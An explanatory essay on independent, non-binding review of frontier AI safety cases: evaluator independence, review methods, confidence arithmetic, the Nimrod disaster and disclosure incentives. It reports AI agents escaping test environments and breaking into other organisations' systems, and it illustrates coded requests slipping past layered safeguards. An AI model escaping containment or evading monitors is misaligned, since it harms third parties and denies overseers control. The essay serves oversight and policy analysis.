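# Independent, Non-Binding Evaluation of AI Developers' Safety Cases Before Regulatory Disputes

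## What a non-binding evaluation of a safety case is, and what it is meant to achieve

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous driving write them, and researchers, governments and AI companies have recently become interested in using them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The developer writes the case, and someone else then has to judge whether the argument and evidence support its conclusion.

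In a non-binding evaluation, a neutral evaluator, who has no stake in the verdict and acts for neither the developer nor the regulator, gives an opinion on the safety case that neither of them has to accept. The evaluation is meant to find weak points while the developer can still fix them, before the developer and regulator have committed to opposing positions. Some courts offer litigants a similar procedure, called early neutral evaluation. The usefulness of evaluating a safety case this way depends heavily on the developer's candour, meaning how completely and accurately it discloses facts that weaken its own case, including facts nobody asked for.

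### A safety case for an AI model

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective, or top claim, is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, defined as a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody can measure a chance that small by watching the system, since even ten million trouble-free years would not be enough. The sketch therefore argues that the model is not capable enough to do harm on that scale even if it tries.

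The developer supports that argument by claiming that the model falls short of every "red line", meaning a capability that a system would need to do such damage. Experts help to set these red lines. As evidence, the developer offers a record of the expert consultation, its test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack the model to find its faults) and a forecast of how far better tools and prompting could improve the model after release. The scope of the case includes a margin for a year of such improvements, and the developer must write a new case once they use it up. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

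The conclusion depends on the claim that the model falls short of the red lines. As an invented example, suppose that a week after finishing the tests, the developer's engineers reran them with better tools and the model came much closer to one of the lines. The rerun is a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them. If the developer leaves it out, the document looks just as convincing as before, and an outsider has no way to notice that anything is missing.

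That omission matters more in a safety case than in an ordinary report, because a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise. This reliance on the developer's argument is also why some critics distrust the method. As Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, these critics think safety cases give false assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

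### How a disagreement runs its course

Usually a developer produces the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Sometimes the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. A non-binding evaluation separates the review from the decision and adds a round of revision between them.

The invented developer described earlier gives its case to the evaluator before the regulator has formed a view. The evaluator reads it, asks questions and might report that the evidence supports the claim about biological weapons but not the one about cyberattacks, because the tests used weaker tools than real users have. The developer can then run better tests, restrict the release, argue back or do nothing. The case next goes to the regulator, with or without the evaluator's opinion, depending on the rules of the scheme. Even if that opinion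 is favourable, the regulator can accept the case, ask its own questions, or investigate and penalise the developer.

The European Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 show how that last stage can escalate. During the summer both companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes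 com IA* (2026). By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

A neutral evaluator might have helped with part of this dispute, since whether a company's documents support its account of its own safeguards is a technical question. Another part is purely legal, and an opinion on a safety case would not resolve it. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents at all, the objection being that it covers models on the market and not models still in testing. A Commission official gave the opposing view in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*,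 saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market.

### Four features that are easy to run together

People call reviewers of this sort independent, advisory or voluntary, and often use any one of these words to mean all of them. The words cover four separate features, and a scheme can have some without the others.

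The evaluator has no enforcement role. It cannot fine, restrict or license the developer, or order it to make changes, and it has no duty to give its findings to a body that can.

An information barrier is an additional rule that keeps what the evaluator learns away from those who could penalise the developer. An evaluator with no duty to report may still choose to publish, or a court may order it to hand over its records. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose expert bodies that would check AI systems and issue findings but would not punish anyone. These bodies would still give the full report, including confidential material, to the relevant regulator or court wherever a company needs to take corrective action. The developer with the awkward rerun may find such an evaluator nearly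 as alarming as the regulator.

Whether an opinion is binding is a separate question from whether the body issuing it can punish a company. Kalkar and colleagues also want an arbitration authority to settle disputes over what a company must show its evaluators. That authority would not fine anyone, but its decisions would be final and legally binding. A regulator, by contrast, can give informal, non-binding advice and still bring a penalty case the following year.

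The last feature is independence from whoever pays. OpenAI's arrangements show that a review can have no enforcement power and its independence can still be in doubt. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. An embedded assessment gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the teams and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. It can also withhold material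 from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

A developer can gain leverage over its evaluator by controlling either access or funding. OpenAI did agree that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but finds that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry, and find ways of being paid that make them less dependent on the companies they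 audit.

A developer may speak freely to an outside reviewer for any of four reasons. The reviewer cannot fine it, a contract keeps the conversation secret, it can ignore the advice, or it pays the reviewer and can choose a friendlier one next time. Relying on the last reason would be a mistake, since the developer's frankness would depend on making the reviewer less neutral. Learning which feature matters would require changing one while holding the others fixed, which is hard to do because most real schemes combine several.

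### Two rival claims about candour

The case for an evaluator without powers is that developers tell more to someone who cannot punish them. If a developer tells the regulator about the rerun, it risks a delay, a fine, or a document that turns up later in a lawsuit. If it tells someone who can do none of this, it risks much less and may get useful advice.

Schwab, who wants stronger enforcement, criticises a New York law in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and makes breaking it a violation. She observes that the sensible response is to write a framework that is easy to comply with, whether or not it improves safety. If she is right, the prospect of a penalty leads developers to weaken their frameworks before any official reads them.

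The opposing claim is that without a credible penalty, a developer has little reason to give anyone bad news. An evaluator who never hears of the rerun cannot hold it against the case, whereas disclosing it leads to a worse opinion and perhaps a delayed launch. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight. Schwab agrees on this point. She would forbid confidentiality agreements that keep an assessor's findings from the regulator, because findings cannot lead to enforcement if nobody with authority sees them.

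Recent events are consistent with both explanations, so they do little to decide between them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that his complaint alleges the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as replying that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports. If the allegation is true, one reader will conclude that companies withhold information from enforcers, and another that the penalty for withholding it was too small or too remote.

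The two claims also conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns whom the developer is talking to and the other concerns what happens if it stays silent. A developer might take the rerun to a neutral evaluator early, while there is time to fix the model, because it fears a heavy penalty from the regulator for hiding it. The evaluator's inability to punish the developer would then be useful only because the regulator can. Kalkar and colleagues propose a milder deterrent than a fine. They want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company cannot improve its result by withholding material. This works only if someone whose view matters to the company sees the finding, but the more people see it, the riskier it is for the developer to talk to the evaluator.

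### What counts as telling more

A developer may volunteer that it repeated its tests with better tools, and what happened, or may say so only when the evaluator asks. A company that would never volunteer a damaging result may still answer a direct question truthfully, if only because lying is riskier than leaving something out. So an evaluator may get full answers and still learn nothing about problems it did not think to ask about. Evidence that people answer questions more fully when their answers are kept confidential does not show that they also volunteer more.

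Late disclosure can also look like concealment when a company did not know what its AI agents were doing. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies do file incident reports, but the Commission lacks the full picture because the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. She said the Commission has learned of some cases from the press.

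A promise of confidentiality cannot get a developer to reveal problems it has not found. To find them, the evaluator needs logs, tests and time inside the company, and this access also reduces how much anyone has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four assurance levels, from the lowest, where the auditor relies largely on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor could rule out materially significant deception. They put the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level and consider the upper two not yet feasible. For now, then, an evaluator of an AI safety case depends a good deal on the developer's honesty.

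### Who can penalise and who can only review, at the end of 2026

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can investigate suspected breaches of the AI Act and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to Bloomberg. The Act's duties already include outside testing. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that developers of very capable models must use external experts, and that her office had asked the largest companies how they do so.

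In the United States, the states have legislated before Congress. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traces similar laws in New York and Illinois to SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which Schwab criticises, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and does not require independent assessment. Illinois's SB 315, in force since July 2026, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits by competent, financially independent outsiders, but only from 2028. Officials can also use much older laws. Bonta's suit rests on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and Reuters reports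 that several other attorneys general are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models. Bills before Congress would require regular outside assessments of the largest developers, but none has become law.

The best-known reviewers have no such powers. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, tests models before release with developers' permission, and Hatheway notes that it receives computing credits from the companies it works with. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the government but works through voluntary agreements with developers, and the UK AI Security Institute also tests models with their developers' cooperation. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed statutory powers for model access and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British policy. Neither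 the Center nor the Institute can fine a developer, but their governments can put pressure on it in other ways, so a cautious developer will want to know who else will receive its documents.

No jurisdiction seems to have a formal scheme that gives a developer and its regulator a neutral, non-binding opinion on a safety case before a dispute. Kalkar and colleagues list the American laws and bills as of October 2026, and a few are similar. California's SB 813, passed in September, lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise and independence, but doesn't require developers to use them. Connecticut's pilot, from May, is perhaps closer. The state may approve up to five expert bodies to assess AI systems, and a company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. An outside opinion can therefore be used in a later dispute, though the dispute is a civil suit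 and the state sets the standards for the assessment.

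## How an evaluator assesses a safety case

No standard sets out how to review a safety case for frontier AI. Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much checking each level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers have to decide for themselves how much is enough. An evaluator can still borrow most of a procedure from older industries. The evaluator settles what is under review, maps the argument, finds the claims that matter most, looks for reasons to doubt them, tests the evidence, checks the developer's factual statements, grades each claim and writes an opinion.

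### Fixing the scope and mapping the argument

The evaluator first records exactly which system the case covers: the model version, its safeguards, the tools it can use, who has access and for how long. If the developer tested one version but plans to release a later one, the rest of the review concerns the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. It helps to agree on those conditions at the start, before the developer has a favourable opinion it wants to keep.

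Next the evaluator maps the argument. Engineers often do this in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) illustrates the format with a factory press. The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in one named plant. One branch below it argues that the design deals with every identified hazard, such as an operator's hands getting trapped, and ends in an inspection report. Context, which explains the terms, and assumptions, which the writer asserts as true without arguing for them, go beside the claims. A map like this makes some weaknesses easy to see. For example, the press argument covers "all identified operating hazards", so it doesn't cover any hazard missing from the list.

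The cyber-misuse case that Barrett and colleagues study is structured similarly. Its top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it, first that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and second that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. An evaluator will probably worry more about the second claim, since it is hard to test for an attack that nobody has thought of.

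The map should also separate what a test measured from what the developer concludes from it. For example, a developer might find that a model solved 4 of 40 hacking tasks and conclude that it cannot help with a serious cyberattack. That conclusion needs an argument about whether the tasks resemble real attacks. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and judging safety cases, includes this separation. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that the conditions for moving from a measurement to a conclusion go in a "sideclaim", which needs its own support. Bloomfield and Rushby think these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

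### Load-bearing claims and shared assumptions

A claim is load-bearing if the conclusion does not hold without it. To find these claims, the evaluator takes each claim in the map and asks what would remain of the case if that claim were false.

Suppose the developer's conclusion about cyberattacks needs three claims to hold. Its tests covered the attacks that matter, its testers drew out the model's full ability, and the model it tested is the one it will release. If the evaluator is 95% sure of each, and the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is

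0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86, or about 86%.

Three claims that each look solid therefore leave about a one-in-seven chance that the argument fails somewhere.

Back-up safeguards work the other way, because the developer needs only one of them to succeed. Suppose it has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added a filter that screens the answers, and set up a monitor that blocks suspicious accounts. Each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same request is

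0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Out of 10,000 dangerous requests, ten get through.

Now suppose that 5% of dangerous requests come in a code that none of the three safeguards can read. All of those get through, along with 0.1% of the rest:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or about 5.1%.

About 510 requests in 10,000 now succeed, about fifty times as many as before. The developer would not notice this if it tested each safeguard separately on ordinary requests, because each would still miss 10%. Improving the safeguards on ordinary requests would barely help, since about 500 requests would still succeed even if each safeguard missed only 1% of ordinary ones. Halving the number of coded requests would roughly halve the number that succeed.

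This is why the evaluator looks for shared assumptions, and should look hardest at those shared by back-ups. If a safety case depends on three claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is between 85% and 95%, however the claims are related. But when three safeguards each miss 10% of all dangerous requests, the chance that all three miss the same request could be anything from zero to 10%. Assuming independence gives 0.1%, which could be a hundred times too low.

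Seemingly separate pieces of evidence can share a weakness in the same way. In the case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the test results, red-team report and forecast might all depend on the assumption that the people prompting the model drew out its full capabilities. The hypothetical rerun with better tools would then undermine all three.

### Looking for defeaters

Developers have blind spots about their own systems, so Barrett and colleagues want to give some of the search for defeaters (reasons the conclusion might be wrong) to outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. A reader can easily believe they have searched for defeaters when they have only checked whether the case seems convincing.

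The search usually produces more doubts than anyone has time to settle. Barrett and colleagues rank them by how much each would lower confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve. They designed this ranking for developers, but it suits an evaluator with only a few weeks just as well. For almost any claim that a model lacks some ability, the question of whether anyone has repeated the tests with better tools would rank near the top, because it directly challenges the conclusion and the developer can answer it in an afternoon.

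A defeater should stay on the list until it has been addressed. In Assurance 2.0, someone must refute it, the developer must change the system or the argument, or the case must record it as a residual concern and explain why the risk is negligible.

### Testing the evidence

Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it would probably have come out differently if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging this with a measure from the statistician I. J. Good:

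log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here C is the claim and E is the evidence. The top of the fraction is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom is the chance if the claim is false. If the two are equal, the logarithm is zero and the evidence is worthless. For the invented developer, C is the claim that the model cannot hack, and E is its failure at a set of hacking tasks. A model that cannot hack will fail the tasks. But if the testers used poor tools, a model that can hack might well fail them too, so the failure would be weak evidence.

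An evaluator can easily overlook weak test evidence when the final confidence figure is high. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with made-up numbers in which correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time and faulty software passes 33% of the time. A pass is thus only about three times as likely for correct software. Confidence after a pass is still 99.5%, mainly because the example assumes about 98.5% confidence before any testing. Faulty software passes so often partly because of a poor "test oracle", the means of deciding what counts as a pass. For a language model, the oracle might be the script that marks its answers. When Bloomfield and Rushby require a high-quality specification before testing begins, the share of faulty systems that pass falls from 33% to 13%.

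An evaluator can test evidence by checking the developer's work or by testing the claim with another method. To check the work, the evaluator reviews the developer's scripts and logs, and perhaps repeats some runs, to see whether the tests produced the reported results. To test the claim another way, the evaluator might, for example, replace the developer's short hacking puzzles with a simulated company network and see how far the model gets.

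| | Checking the developer's own work | Testing the claim by another method |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Little or none, or enough to repeat a sample of tests | Extensive access to the release version, and often to one with its safeguards off |
| Documents | Test scripts, settings, full logs and records of abandoned runs | A description of the system and how people will use it, with fewer internal records |
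| Developer's staff time | Engineers to explain the records, and lawyers to clear them | Engineers to set up access and fix technical problems |
| What it can miss | A test that measures the wrong thing | A damaging result that the developer left out |

Each approach can miss what the other is good at finding, so an evaluator with enough time should use both. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures instead of only validating the company's. They also list material a deep review might use, including model internals, training and governance records, and staff interviews.

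All this takes a lot of the developer's staff time. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, expect compliance reviews to occupy employees, senior managers and lawyers, and to last longer when relevant information is scattered across teams. They suggest appointing one member of staff to handle the reviewer's requests and involving lawyers early.

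A second method adds the most confidence in a claim when it does not share the first method's assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine being 95% confident in a claim about some software because of testing, and 90% confident because of static analysis, in which a tool inspects the code without running it. If the two methods are independent, multiplying the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose only 90% confidence that the methods are diverse and independent enough, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%.

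That result is hard to accept as a measure of belief because it is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and a second favourable analysis should not make anyone less sure. Their formula for completely overlapping evidence would give 95%, which seems a more sensible floor. The developer can then argue for a higher figure by showing that the methods would not fail for the same reasons.

### Cross-checks in place of legal powers

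An evaluator who cannot demand documents or punish a false answer has to make false or incomplete answers hard to maintain. Evaluators usually do this by asking more than one source about the same fact before the sources can agree on what to say.

An assurance checklist is a list of factual assumptions that the evaluator asks the developer to confirm or deny in writing. METR has used one in its reviews. The list works best when each item is specific enough to be plainly true or false. "Testing was thorough" is useless because it is too vague to be shown false. A better item is "Nobody at the company has run these tests with stronger tools since 1 March." If someone had, the company would have to disclose the rerun, or an engineer who knew about it would have to contradict the statement.

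A badly worded checklist can make a bad process look good. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found an example in a questionnaire about hazard logs, the records in which engineers list what could go wrong with a system. One question is whether there is information on the competence of the staff. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long record of incompetence who work independently and have attended the right workshops. The correct answer is yes, because there is plenty of information on their competence, even though all of it is bad. If the other questions are answered just as literally, the questionnaire yields very high confidence in their log. An evaluator can catch this mistake by checking how the developer would answer each item if the underlying facts were terrible.

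Interviews help the evaluator check the written answers. The evaluator should talk to engineers who have not seen the official version, preferably before the company has finished writing it. If the company states on the checklist that there were no reruns but a tester mentions one, the evaluator can investigate the discrepancy. An open question, such as what worried the engineer most about the tests, can also reveal problems that nobody thought to put on the checklist. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about compliance problems they have not raised with senior management, but warn that employees may also censor themselves.

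Homewood and colleagues recommend a single contact person to save time, but this could make the problem worse. Someone who arranges every interview and passes on every question can easily prepare the answers, even without meaning to hide anything. The contact person can handle the logistics, but the evaluator should choose whom to interview and talk to them without the contact person in the room.

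Finally, the evaluator can publish a list of what the developer refused to provide, without revealing the material. Some refusals are reasonable, since a leak of model weights or security details could do great harm. The list can record what the evaluator asked for, whether the developer refused, delayed or redacted it, the reason given, and which claim the gap affects. Readers can then see which parts of the case depend on the developer's word, though they cannot tell whether the developer is hiding unfavorable evidence.

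These checks catch contradictions and gaps, but not an honest mistake that everyone at the company shares, because the checklist, the interviews and the documents will all agree.

### Grading the claims and writing the opinion

The evaluator can now grade each claim. A short scale is probably enough: supported, supported under stated conditions, not established, or false. Grading claim by claim stops a developer from using strong evidence about biological weapons to make up for weak evidence about cyberattacks. If the conclusion needs both claims, it can be no better supported than the weaker one.

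Small doubts can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby call a residual concern "minor" if it is tolerable alone but many like it might not be, and "manageable" if the whole group stays below the threshold for worry. Their example is items that an automated code checker cannot decide and a human has to review. Ten of these might be acceptable, but a hundred would not be. "Negligible" concerns are harmless even in large numbers, while a "significant" one is too serious to leave as a residual concern.

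The distinction between "false" and "not established" deserves the most attention in the opinion. Suppose the developer claims that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. If the evaluator watches the model break into a realistic test network, the claim is false, and further testing will not change that. If the evaluator finds only that the developer's tests used weak tools, the claim is not established. It may still be true, but finding out requires better tests.

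Both findings mean that the safety case fails as written, because the developer has to show that the system is safe. But a regulator will overreact if it reads "not established" as "dangerous", and a developer will do too little if it reads the phrase as "nobody found a problem". The opinion should also explain why the claim is not established. The developer may have skipped a test it could easily run or refused to share the results, or the field may not yet have a good test. The developer can fix the problem by itself only in the first two cases.

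Slides from NCC Group (2024) suggest wording for the overall verdict, in which the evaluator judges the system adequately safe, unsafe and so on "on the basis of this case and an examination of other relevant documentation". This wording is useful because it ties the verdict to what the evaluator has examined. For a frontier model, the evaluator would add the version, the conditions under which the opinion lapses and the list of refusals.

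Before the opinion is final, the developer should have a chance to correct factual errors in it. Brundage and colleagues support structured opportunities to do so, as long as the company cannot use them to put undue pressure on the conclusions. For example, the developer could point out that the evaluator tested the March version instead of the April one, but asking for the wording "largely supported" would not be a factual correction.

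### The dispute over numerical confidence

Safety engineers have long disputed whether an evaluator should print a figure like the 86% from the earlier calculation on the front page of the opinion.

Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found counterexamples to nine. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example from which to build one. One counterexample concerns a system with 21 hazards and good evidence that the developer has dealt with each. When they change the evidence on one hazard to strongly suggest that the developer has not dealt with it, the calculated support for the claim that the system is safe falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the argument still passes. When they then merge nineteen of the well-covered hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the figure drops to 0.08. With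 another technique, confidence that the list of hazards is complete can fall from 99.9% to 0.1% while confidence in safety falls only from 90% to 86%.

Graydon and Holloway worry that engineers will use a good overall number to justify ignoring a bad underlying result. They also object that proponents rely mostly on illustrative examples. They propose more convincing studies, which would test whether different people get similar answers from the same argument, whether different but equally acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

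Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method escapes these counterexamples because reviewers calculate confidence only for an argument that they have found logically sound and that has survived a search for defeaters. In the example with 21 hazards, reviewers would already have rejected the claim with the bad evidence. This is a good answer to the counterexamples, but it relies on reviewers to catch the bad claim. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that if reviewers miss it, the averaging formula they recommend for separate hazards can hide it too. They also defend their method by argument, without the kind of empirical test that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

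They have also stopped recommending two of their older formulas for general use. One multiplies the confidence in each claim, as in the 86% example, and the other adds up the doubts. Both give very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument. When Barrett and colleagues applied the formulas to a small part of a frontier AI safety case, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven components to be 95% confident in the conclusion. They doubt that anyone could reach such figures when the components involve judgements about the future, though they note that an argument with several independent lines of support might do better.

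The newer method does not always help. Barrett and colleagues also considered the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function offline within a week. The developer would first have to detect the new kind of attack, then revise the safety case and then remove the system. Confidence in the three steps was 48%, 81% and 56%, and multiplying these gives about 22% for the whole claim. Bloomfield and Rushby revisited this example and concluded that multiplying is right here, because each step depends on the ones before it.

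Even 95% confidence may be far too little when the safety target is strict. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for combining the risk if the argument is right with the risk if it is wrong:

R = P × R(right) + (1 − P) × R(wrong)

The target in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a yearly risk of catastrophe below one in ten million. If the evaluator is 95% confident in the argument, and the yearly risk is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong (a figure chosen only for illustration), the overall risk is about one in 20,000, or 500 times the target. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong, so the developer would gain very little by arguing that the risk is one in a billion instead of one in ten million. To lower the overall risk much, it would have to make the argument more reliable, or make the system less dangerous if the argument fails.

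To make the inputs more consistent, Barrett and colleagues propose having language models estimate the probabilities using a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds. Others could then repeat the process and get similar figures. But as Graydon and Holloway observe, a reviewer who always answers "medium confidence" also gives perfectly repeatable answers, so repeatability doesn't show that the figures are right.

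The two sides disagree less in practice than their argument suggests. Graydon and Holloway accept some calculation, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not want a number to decide whether a system is safe. An evaluator can reasonably use numbers during the assessment to see which claim most reduces confidence in the conclusion, or what happens if two safeguards share a weakness. Grades and reasons are better for the published opinion, because a reader may mistake "86%" for a measurement.

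### Whether reviewers agree, and what they miss

Grades also depend on judgement, and there is little evidence on how reliable that judgement is. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students assess steps in safety arguments on a five-point scale. The students assessed some steps twice, with the same premises and conclusion, and their two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the kind of step.

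The experiment measured whether each person's judgments were consistent. It did not measure how far different reviewers agree or how often they notice a real flaw. Students may also be less consistent than experienced reviewers. Graydon and Holloway also discuss a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that one structured technique would lead to more accurate assessments. However, the survey recorded their opinions after a presentation and did not test their accuracy. A cautious evaluator would have two people separately grade each claim that the safety case depends on, then compare notes and report any remaining disagreement.

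The Nimrod disaster shows how badly a review can fail when everyone involved starts from the same belief. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. According to the official review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The review, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

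The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The work suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review found that the task had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise" (quoted in Bruxelles2, 2009). It also faulted the ministry and QinetiQ for failing to ask intelligent questions, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, later welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

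The Nimrod nominally had three layers of checking: the manufacturer, a government team and an outside adviser. They failed together, much like the three safeguards that could not read the same code. The adviser was independent but made little difference, so hiring an outsider is not enough. If a developer's earlier AI models have caused no disaster, the developer could also come to assume that the next one is safe, and so could an evaluator who has reviewed several of those models. One precaution is for the evaluator to write down how the new system might cause serious harm before reading the developer's account of why it will not.

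## What economic theory predicts about disclosure to someone who cannot punish

Checklists, interviews and repeated tests make it harder for a developer to leave things out, but an evaluator still learns many facts only if the developer chooses to share them. Economists have modelled such choices for more than forty years. In their models, each party acts in its own interests and expects the others to do the same. The models are much simpler than any real company, but their assumptions are explicit, so readers can ask which ones hold for a neutral evaluator of an AI safety case.

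### When nobody can check what the developer says

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a speaker who knows a fact and a listener who has to act on it. The speaker faces no penalty for anything said, and the listener cannot verify any of it. If the two want different things, the speaker will at best reveal a range in which the fact lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and corrected mistakes in the original proof, leaving the theorem intact.

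Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the developer knows the true value. A regulator chooses, on the same scale, how freely the developer may release the model, and wants that number to equal the model's safety. The developer always wants it to be 0.2 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the regulator's choice and the number that side wanted.

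If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer at 0.5 would claim 0.7. The regulator would expect this and discount the claim, so exact figures would become meaningless. With a single message, the developer can credibly convey at most whether safety is below or above 0.1. The regulator then picks the middle of the reported range, 0.05 or 0.55. A developer at exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. The regulator can identify the worst tenth of models but cannot tell the rest apart. If the developer wanted 0.25 more freedom instead of 0.2, a single message would convey nothing.

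In this argument, information is lost because the developer dislikes what the listener will do with it, whether or not the listener can punish. If an evaluator with no enforcement role will sway the regulator, the developer has the same reason to exaggerate to the evaluator. The developer would give the exact figure to a consultant who wanted only what the developer wants, but that consultant would not be neutral.

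### What a mediator without power can add

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) adds a neutral third party to this model. The developer reports privately to the third party, who then recommends a decision to the regulator. The regulator may ignore the recommendation if it comes from a mediator but must follow it if it comes from an arbitrator.

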